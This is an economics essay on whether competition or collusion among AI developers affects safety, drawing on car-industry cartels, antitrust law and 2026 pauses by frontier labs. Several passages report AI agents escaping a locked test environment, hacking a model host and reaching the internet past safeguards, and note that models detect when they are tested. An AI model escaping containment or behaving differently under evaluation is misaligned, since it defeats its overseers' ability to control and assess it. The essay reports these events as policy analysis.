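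| Insured banks | The deposit insurer | Insured depositors have little reason to | Yes, if the bank fails |
| Nuclear reactors | The owner for a shutdown, the public for a disaster | No | Yes |
| Emissions testing | People who breathe the exhaust | No, they prefer leniency | Only if the authorities catch the garage |

Airline passengers have good reason to care about safety, but the economist Ian Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on it. He blames market failures for the lack of difference in safety between mainstream airlines.

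An AI developer's customers fit several rows of the table. A hospital that buys a model to answer patients' questions wants it to be accurate, because the hospital will get the complaints about wrong answers. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack looks for leniency, as the driver of a dirty car does. Most customers have no particular reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would harm everyone, including people who never use the model. More competition should therefore make models more accurate for the hospital and make it easier for the attacker to find a lenient one, but do little to protect against such a disaster.

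### Can rivals agree to be less safe?

If competition pushes some firms to be safer, rivals may want to agree not to compete on safety. In January 1969 the US Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of making such an agreement about equipment to reduce smog. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing or publicizing the equipment, to share the patents, and to install new devices only on dates they had all accepted.

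California law gave the companies a reason to coordinate. The state could require a device on new cars once officials had certified two that worked. A carmaker that moved early could therefore force its competitors to pay for similar equipment. According to the government, the companies agreed in 1964 to tell California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. That June, the state certified four devices made by independent manufacturers. The carmakers then fitted controls to their 1966 models.

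The companies settled the case later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegations were never tested at trial. The settlement barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls and made them license existing patents to others for free. It also restricted joint statements to regulators, because they had allegedly used their agreement to mislead regulators about what was possible.

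German carmakers made a narrower agreement about diesel cars. These cars can inject a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into their exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Drivers notice these inconveniences, but most of the pollution harms other people.

In July 2021 the European Commission decided that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had colluded on this technology from June 2009 to October 2014. They had agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and shared an understanding of average AdBlue consumption. Each company therefore knew that the others were unlikely to clean exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had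 revealed the cartel. The companies admitted taking part, which makes this better evidence than the American case.

The agreements lasted even though economists consider collusion on research very difficult. The carmakers had an easier task than hiding or slowing an entire research programme, because they agreed on installation dates and tank sizes, which a competitor could check by looking at a finished car.

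Both cases are evidence against the idea that a less competitive industry will be safer. Having only a few carmakers made it easier for all of them to hold back together, and their profits did not lead them to do more. But an agreement can also support safety. If AI developers agreed on a minimum amount of testing, each could still do more. An agreement that nobody would test more than the others, or release a better safeguard first, would resemble the carmakers' agreements. It would also deprive regulators of evidence that something better was possible.

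### Would competition make AI safer?

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a theoretical model to argue that competition can encourage safety among companies that use AI models. In the paper's model, a single AI provider sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking can damage the agency's reputation or lead to a fine.

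The provider first decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every agency. It then negotiates a fee with each of them. The agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. More training reduces accidents, which lowers the cost of each sale, so a safer agency can sell more and take some of its rivals' business.

If the agencies made their decisions together, they would ignore the business they took from each other and do less safety training. Tsoy's formula for the level of safety an agency chooses is

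(βbA / λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

Here b is how much accidents cost the agency, β is how quickly extra training data reduces them, and λ is the price of the data. A is how much profit the agency gains when its cost per sale falls. A is (2 + γ(m – 2)) / (2 – γ) times as large when m agencies compete as when they coordinate, where γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones.

The table uses these formulas with β = 1 and γ = 0.5, and shows safety relative to a level of 100 for two competing agencies. The calculations assume that market size stays the same and that the agencies still do some of their own training.

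| Number of agencies | Safety level if they compete | Safety level that maximizes the industry's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

Competing agencies always choose more safety than they would if they coordinated (comparing columns). But each agency chooses less safety as more competitors arrive (comparing rows), because it sells less and has less to gain from lowering its costs.

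The provider may reverse this decline. Its training benefits every agency, so it has more reason to invest when there are more of them to charge. With enough agencies, it does all the safety training itself.

But the provider may also do too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription, and must collect four times as much data to double the effect of its training. Tsoy's formulas imply that, as long as the agencies also do some training, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's profit. The agencies make up the shortfall in safety, but at a higher total cost.

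Tsoy also finds that shifting part of the existing legal liability from the agencies to the provider does not affect safety, because the provider passes the cost on in its fees. Higher fines for accidents increase safety, but they may discourage some companies from using AI.

These results are weak evidence about a race between frontier developers. Tsoy expects that adding providers would lower their fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety, but this is only a sketch of an extension, and it omits any race to build the best model. In the main model, Tsoy also assumes that safety training never makes an AI model less useful and that all the companies are alike.

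Most importantly, Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. The agencies care about safety because accidents cost them money. If all the harm fell on other people and nobody fined the agencies, b would be zero and they would do no safety training, however fiercely they competed. The emissions-testing garages were in roughly that position.

### How much do AI developers spend on safety?

No audited public figure seems to exist for any frontier developer's total safety spending in 2025 or 2026. Gan's 5% is an assumption. Anthropic's accounts, as Tom's Hardware describes them, don't list safety separately. Moving 1% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 from safety to capabilities would have shifted about $90 million without changing the total.

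Developers publish more about their plans than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These documents explain how a company intends to manage risks as its models become more capable, though most such measures were still voluntary. Readers can use the frameworks to judge what a company has promised, but a promise to test a model doesn't show how many people will do the testing or how long they will have.

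Even a numerical promise can be hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI had not published figures that would have let outsiders check whether it was keeping the promise.

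Outside grants are easier to see but much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, with Anthropic among its backers. The whole fund is less than Anthropic spent on compute in an average day in the first half of 2026. The fund's size doesn't measure what developers spend on safety internally.

A published total would also depend on what a company counted. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model to refuse harmful requests, $50 million protecting it from theft and $20 million studying whether it deceives its makers. The developer could report $170 million of safety spending, although much of it makes the product easier to sell or protects the company's property. Someone worried about losing control of AI might count only the $20 million. The travel agencies' training to avoid bad legal advice would count as safety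 spending under Tsoy's definition, but it might do nothing to reduce the risk of losing control.

Rose faced a similar problem with airlines. She couldn't reliably measure maintenance, training or equipment quality, so she counted accidents. Aviation authorities define an accident by death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. AI has no such agreed definition, and safety tests are an imperfect substitute for counting accidents. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

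Even with good figures, it would be hard to tell how competition affects safety spending at the frontier. Rose had 726 yearly observations of airlines and could only just detect a difference of about 7% in accident rates. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and most have sold AI models for just a few years.

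## What does slowing down cost a developer, and who has done it?

A developer that pauses research still has to pay for its chips, so the cost of pausing depends on how much it can earn by using them for something else and how many customers it later loses to a rival that didn't pause.

A hypothetical lab pays $40 billion a year for compute it can't cancel. It uses half for capability research and half for inference, which earns $40 billion. For one year, the lab moves $10 billion of compute out of research.

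If customers are waiting for capacity, the lab can use the freed chips to serve them. Each dollar of inference compute earns $2, so revenue rises by $20 billion. If the lab already serves everyone who wants its model, the chips sit idle. Revenue doesn't change and the lab still owes $40 billion, so the pause neither costs nor saves it any money that year.

The lab loses customers later. Suppose a rival spends the year building a better model and then takes 10% of the lab's revenue for three years, or $12 billion in total. Nearly all of that is lost profit, because the lab's compute bill stays the same.

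| Revenue lost to the rival afterwards | Net effect if customers are waiting | Net effect if demand is already met |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$20 billion | $0 |
| 10% for three years | +$8 billion | –$12 billion |
| 25% for three years | –$10 billion | –$30 billion |

If customers are waiting, the lab gains overall as long as it later loses less than $20 billion, or half a year's revenue. For shorter pauses, the limit is half a month's revenue for each month of pause. If no customers are waiting, the lab has no gain to offset the loss.

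A queue also reduces the later loss, because waiting customers replace some of those who leave, and a rival that is short of chips can't take on every customer who wants to switch. A pause therefore costs a developer less when compute is scarce than when it is plentiful.

Price, growth and contract length could change these figures a lot. The lab has to sell 50% more inference, and if it must cut its price by a third to do so, it gains nothing. Growth matters even more. If revenue doubles every year, losing 10% of it for the next three years costs $56 billion, far more than the freed chips could earn. Some compute may also be on short contracts, and a lab that can hand back $10 billion of rented chips saves that amount even if no customers are waiting for more inference.

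If the rival slows down too, the later loss mostly disappears, which is why developers who say they want to slow down also say they want their rivals to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), the essay that started the public argument in September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

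### Who has slowed down alone?

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The condition makes commercial sense because a lab with a long lead can stop for a while and keep most of its customers, while one level with its rivals may lose them quickly.

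OpenAI paused first, after its agents escaped a locked test environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company said in August that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

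OpenAI paused again in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This time the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. In late September it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model whose researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

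OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the model, so it gave up the sales and saved none of the training cost, unlike a developer that delays a run before starting it.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said in November that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it didn't give a figure. Greg Brockman, its president, said the company had also moved engineers and paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

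Anthropic's first pauses were smaller. Over the summer it halted outside cybersecurity tests and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions.

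On November 30, Anthropic announced a longer delay. It had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning that the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, which sets it apart from OpenAI's pauses. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

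Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay. Lotz also reports that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

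In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at least $1.4 billion of compute every six weeks on work other than serving customers and free users. Its quarterly compute bill has roughly doubled since then, so the figure may have been around $3 billion by November. The six-week delay probably cost less than that in compute, because it freed only some of those chips and Anthropic could use them for other work.

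The lost time probably matters more. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it. Any loss of customers would begin only once the delayed model would otherwise have been on sale.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the delay changed anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. That is a reason to believe pretraining really stopped, but outsiders can't tell from the statement what Anthropic would have done otherwise, and employees who thought the new schedule was normal would have nothing to expose.

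### What have developers done together?

In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, employees of the leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A few days later, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own AI company.

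The letter asked for the ability to slow down but didn't commit anyone to using it. OpenAI's official response, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Axios described the developers as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing, whatever the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that is true only when the danger is low. When the danger is somewhat higher, tools for checking would matter more than promises.

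By mid-August, frontier AI development looked calm. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the developers had no formal agreement. They could slow down at the same time without one because the Hugging Face attack had given them all the same reason to check their own systems.

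In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might pace its development, perhaps with other labs, but that some labs might refuse, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). In his essay, published days later on September 12, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and because he feared that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

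Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

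The replies were friendly but committed the other developers to little.

- **Sam Altman** agreed and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Two days after the essay, he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. He also said it now wrote a "safety case", an argument that a planned training run would be safe, before major runs, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.
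- **Elon Musk** wrote "Dario is right." He then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.
- **Demis Hassabis**, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In July he had proposed a standards body to test frontier models.
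- **Mark Zuckerberg**, Meta's chief executive, didn't endorse the call. He argued that developers already have a strong reason to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

Musk was describing restraint in sales, whereas Amodei wanted restraint in research. Keeping a model private helps if the main danger is criminals misusing a public one, but it does much less if the danger is a model escaping from the company's own computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

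Zuckerberg's argument is weaker when the harm falls mostly on people other than the customer, as with emissions tests. But a developer that refuses to join a slowdown can still be cautious. Zuckerberg also pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on September 29 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the November essay that explained the training delay,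 Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

| What a developer can hold back | What developers did alone | What they did together |
|---|---|---|
| Price | OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices | No announced agreement |
| Output and capacity | OpenAI shelved a model but went on selling others | No announced agreement |
| Capability research | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training | Statements of support, with no common limit |
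| Safety spending | Both moved engineers to safety or security work | Similar promises on evaluators, and the White House accord |

Every company that paused capability research did so alone. Companies cooperated most on safety measures, which let each one keep developing models at its own speed.

Even the promise on evaluators has been hard to keep. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in, but says they haven't provided the full access employees get, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about two days of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. It is one of the few figures on what any developer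 spends on outside checks.

### Did prices or building plans change?

Nothing in the price record looks like restraint. The summer's price cuts continued after the July letter.

Anthropic kept adding capacity. *The Black Box Problem* (2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, reports that the company signed its first Australian data centre lease in the same week as the replies to Amodei's essay. Anthropic's listed compute commitments rose from $518 billion in an earlier draft of its share filing to about $895 billion in November. The two totals may not cover exactly the same commitments, but such a large difference is hard to reconcile with a plan to build less.

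Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* found that developers across the industry were still investing heavily in more capable systems while calling for a slower pace. It noted that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. No developer seems to have tied a pause to a cut in capital spending, though a cut decided that autumn might not appear in the accounts until 2027 or later.

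Buying more chips doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, since a developer can use them to serve customers or study safety. But it makes a future slowdown harder, because the company will owe more each year and need more revenue to cover the payments. The chips will also be available for research if the company changes its mind.

Research was speeding up as well. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The review shows that the smaller pauses of the summer had not offset the help researchers were getting from AI. It came out some weeks before Anthropic announced its delay, so it can't show what the delay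 did.

### Caution or a cartel?

David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, answered Amodei and Altman on September 13 by telling them to go ahead and slow down. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were a duopoly and could slow down whenever they liked. He said they didn't need a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or a regulator whose approval would replace product liability.

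Sacks also argued that slowing down was partly in the companies' own interest. A damaging cyberattack could expose either company to enormous claims, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. After the Hugging Face attack, he thought it was good business to give up some power for reliability. If the companies refused to slow down unless they got the rules they preferred, he would take it as proof that they wanted to capture the regulators or influence the election.

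The American Conservative argues that regulation would hurt newcomers, because large companies can afford audits and legal work that would put a small one out of business. It suggests that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. It also objects that METR has financial and family ties to people at Anthropic.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race, making a profit and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down.

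A joint slowdown could be profitable without raising prices. Suppose the hypothetical lab and an equal rival each plan to double their spending on research compute next year, from $20 billion to $40 billion, just to keep up with each other. If both stay at $20 billion, each saves $20 billion and neither loses customers. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, makes a similar point in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the longer Chinese version of a UA.News article. He says each better model costs much more than the last, so investors can see a clearer path to profit if developers stop trying to outspend each other.

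The developers answer that they need common rules because a careful company suffers if its rivals aren't. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that it wants many companies to succeed. Amodei argues that only a law can bind developers who won't cooperate voluntarily. He says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, although UA.News notes that he doesn't say where that line should be.

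Amodei also answers part of Sacks's charge in his November essay. He writes that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from liability, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws. A company trying to replace product liability with a friendly regulator would probably not ask for either. But a company's lobbying matters more than its chief executive's essays. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked in October, and that one of its lobbyists then promised to revise the part on whether federal law would override state law.

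The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. UA.News quotes his argument that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while AI regulation has become a prominent public issue on which business has less influence. His argument is weaker for details of a bill that few voters will follow, such as the size of company it covers.

Anthropic's share price doesn't settle the question either. The shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, perhaps because investors expected a slowdown to be profitable, but UA.News reports that a broker also recommended the shares and an MSCI stock index added them that day. Based on UA.News's figures for the share offering, the rise was worth more than $250 billion, far more than anyone could save by delaying one training run for six weeks. Investors may also have thought that the delay made an expensive accident less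 likely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, so it also had its reputation to consider.

Since caution and self-interest can both lead a developer to slow down, better evidence would come from cases where they lead to different choices.

If developers were restricting output to raise prices, prices would rise and customers would wait while usable chips sat idle. In 2026 prices fell and Anthropic was short of chips, which is evidence against an ordinary price cartel. It isn't evidence against an agreement to save money on research, because that could also lower prices. Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026) reports that four chatbot subscribers have sued over an alleged agreement of this kind.

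A company trying to keep rivals out would favour rules that are costly for small developers and open-weight models. Amodei has proposed that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. This delay would burden the leading developers most, because they have the strongest models. Critics who see the rules as a way to keep rivals out would have a stronger case if the final bill dropped the delay but kept expensive audits for everyone.

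A developer that slows down for safety should move people and chips to safety work and let outsiders confirm it, while one that only wants to save money would cut its total research budget. Anthropic has reported the staff it moved but not the compute. An evaluator with full access could check both.

Anthropic delayed its training run while it was at or near the front, after a summer in which customers wanted more compute than it had. A lab that wasn't motivated by caution would also have lost little by pausing in those conditions, so the delay doesn't show whether Anthropic would hold back when doing so is expensive. A delay by a developer that had fallen behind and had idle chips would be much stronger evidence of caution, because the developer would lose customers and gain nothing in return.

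## Could an agreement to slow down hold, and would it be legal?

Every developer that paused research in 2026 decided alone. Suppose the leading developers instead agreed to use no more than 30% of their compute for research until outside evaluators approved their safety work. The agreement would last only if each member expected to lose by breaking it, and a court could still strike it down. Price cartels face the same problems, but rivals can see a price more easily than a research project. Also, some of the companies best placed to profit from a slowdown would never have joined the agreement.

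### How many developers would have to agree?

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) count three companies at the frontier, "maybe three and a half". The three are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with xAI as the possible fourth. Adding Meta would bring the total to five.

An agreement to slow down is easier to sustain when the group is small and cheating is caught quickly. The table shows the highest interest rate at which no member gains by cheating, based on the usual condition for stable collusion.

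| Number of developers | Rivals respond after six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125% | 50% | 22% |
| 4 | 78% | 33% | 15% |
| 5 | 56% | 25% | 12% |
| 8 | 31% | 14% | 7% |

Investors in a risky young company may want a return of 20% or 30% a year. Four AI developers with such investors could sustain an agreement to slow down if they responded to cheating within a year, but not if they took two years.

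These figures come from a model of price cuts. They may be too pessimistic about whether an agreement would hold, because a developer that cheated on research would probably win fewer customers at first than a firm that undercut everyone's price. But the developer would still have the better model after its rivals found out, and the figures are too optimistic in that respect.

### Would other developers catch up?

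Goldstein and Salib argue that high training costs don't protect the leaders for long, because the best model in the world is enormously expensive to train but cheap to match six months later. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and DeepSeek V3, which a Chinese company released that December. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have regularly published open-weight models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier.

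Goldstein and Salib expect this to continue because performance rises slowly with training compute, and because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute. Suppose ten times as much compute lowers a model's error rate by 10%. A $1 billion training run then produces a model with only 11% more errors than a $10 billion run. If the compute needed for a given result also falls by two-thirds every year, a developer spending $1 billion could match the $10 billion model in about two years.

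Two years is much longer than six months, so on these numbers followers would need some other help to stay so close. They might increase their own budgets, hire the leaders' staff, read their papers or train on their models' answers. Followers that depend on the leaders' discoveries would also slow down if those discoveries stopped.

Some of the evidence that catching up is cheap is also weaker than it looks. Goldstein and Salib cite a report that DeepSeek trained a model for $294,000, but that figure covered only the last stage of training. The base model had cost nearly $6 million, and neither figure included the cost of earlier experiments.

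The opposing view is that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib attribute it mainly to the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman. On this view, the leaders pay for training runs that rivals won't risk matching, attract users with cheap products, and use data from those users to improve their models. Goldstein and Salib reply that user data matters less now because developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, so a newcomer needs good practice problems with checkable answers more than millions of users.

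Their reply deals with data better than with scale. If the leaders' budgets quadruple every year, a follower that can stay close on a tenth of the leader's budget still has to quadruple its own. Many customers also pay for the best model available today. Few businesses on Ramp had moved to Chinese or open-source models by September 2026, although some are free to download. Businesses still have to pay for chips to run them.

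A slowdown would weaken this protection, because the leaders' budgets would grow more slowly and followers could match them more easily. The next table shows how long followers would take to catch up if they kept improving at the leaders' old speed.

| Leaders' speed under the agreement | Followers start six months behind | Followers start twelve months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of full speed | 30 months | 60 months |
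| 50% of full speed | 12 months | 24 months |
| Complete pause | 6 months | 12 months |

A joint six-week pause would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead. An agreement to halve the pace could last a year before companies outside it caught up, but its members would probably start losing customers well before then. Once the outside companies had caught up, they would set the pace, and members would have little reason to stay in the agreement. Chinese producers ended the vitamin B6 cartel in a similar way.

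Followers weaken the commercial case for a slowdown more than the safety case. A follower that only matches the leaders' models takes their customers but doesn't make the most advanced AI more dangerous. It does add another company where something can go wrong, and anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A follower that could go past the agreed limit would be a greater problem, but going past it would probably require much more compute than catching up did.

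American restrictions on chip exports may therefore affect how long a slowdown could last. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of both parties also wanted stricter limits on chip sales. Earlier policy had been looser, and by May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

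Using chip limits to protect a slowdown makes it harder to bring China in. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Amodei's essay mentioned wanting to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. The state newspaper *China Daily* compared his proposal to a club that drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. A Chinese developer has no commercial reason to join an agreement designed to keep it behind.

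### What could an embedded evaluator see?

Economists think collusion on research is unlikely, mainly because rivals can't watch each other's laboratories. Amodei's embedded evaluators would partly solve this. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the evaluators would use their employee-like access to check that a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents as they happen and assess how its models behave. American bank supervisors already work inside large banks this way.

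An evaluator could check a compute limit by counting chips. Suppose a lab has a million chips and may use 300,000 of them for research. If its suppliers' bills confirm the million and its records show 620,000 chips serving customers, 80,000 are unaccounted for even if the lab uses its full research allowance. In three months, those chips could provide about 170 million chip-hours of computing.

Some forms of cheating would be much harder to find.

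| What the developer does | What an evaluator would probably see |
|---|---|
| Starts a large training run above the limit | The run itself, since it occupies many chips for weeks |
| Splits the work into many small experiments | The total, if the evaluator adds them up |
| Calls capability research safety research | The work, but its purpose is a matter of judgment |
| Trains on a partner's computers | Nothing, unless the evaluator can also inspect contracts and payments |
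| Finds a better training method | Little, until someone tests the resulting model |

The last of these wouldn't even break a limit on compute. If researchers make training three times as efficient every year, a lab that holds its research compute constant still gains as much each year as if it had tripled it. Albert Fink had a similar problem on the American railways, because he could count the wagons but couldn't see the secret discounts.

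An evaluator could test the models and count the chips, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Evaluators who rely on the developer for fees or access may also hesitate to accuse it.

An evaluator that worked inside four laboratories could also reveal one company's plans to the others. That would worry antitrust officials, and it could encourage companies to race if they learned how close their rivals were. An evaluator that reported only whether each company had kept to its limit would avoid most of both problems.

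### Punishing a developer that speeds up

Cartel members can match a rival's price cut the same day. Developers that caught a cheater could move chips from customers back to research almost as fast, but training new models would take months, during which the cheater would keep its lead.

If firms responded to a violation by racing again, they would bring back the danger they had agreed to reduce. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a renewed race deters firms from breaking the agreement only when that danger is moderate.

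A financial penalty would be safer. Suppose six months of cheating is worth $5 billion to a developer and evaluators have a 50% chance of catching it. If each member deposits more than $10 billion and loses the deposit when caught, a developer would lose money on average by cheating. Members could also compensate each other, as the vitamin A producers did. A developer that exceeded its research limit would give compute to those below theirs. But if the agreement is illegal, no American court will enforce the deposit or the compensation.

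The members would probably argue about the limits before anyone cheated. Holland & Knight describe an agreement based on checkpoints. For example, once a model could break into software on its own at an agreed success rate, it would have to pass certain safety tests before its developer went further. If the leading developer is three months ahead and needs three months to pass, it loses its lead. It would prefer an equal limit on everyone's rate of progress because that would preserve its lead, and a trailing developer would like such a limit less for the same reason.

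Limits on research inputs would also affect members unequally. A cap on training compute would favour developers with better methods. A cap on using AI to improve AI would most restrict companies that already rely on it heavily, such as Anthropic. Google can pay for research out of its advertising profits, while a developer that depends on new investment may have to show progress before its next funding round. Zuckerberg, who didn't endorse a slowdown, runs a company that owns huge data centres.

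### What would an American court call it?

The Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", which the Supreme Court has long interpreted as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts condemn some agreements per se, meaning without examining their effects. Holland & Knight lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output in this category. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

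The choice between them would probably decide the case. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, since competitors would be limiting the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce. They think an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own development timetable, would look very different.

Developers could answer that a cap on research frees chips to serve customers, so it may increase the number of tokens on sale. That argument might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. The developers would then have to explain how customers benefit from models that improve more slowly.

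### Why is safety a weak defence?

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing a fee. The society said competitive bidding would encourage engineers to offer low prices, do careless work and endanger the public. The argument was at least plausible, since a badly designed bridge can kill people who had no part in choosing the engineer.

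In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a defendant can justify an agreement by showing that competition itself is harmful. It held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition. Congress had decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so anyone who thought an industry too dangerous for competition had to persuade Congress. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

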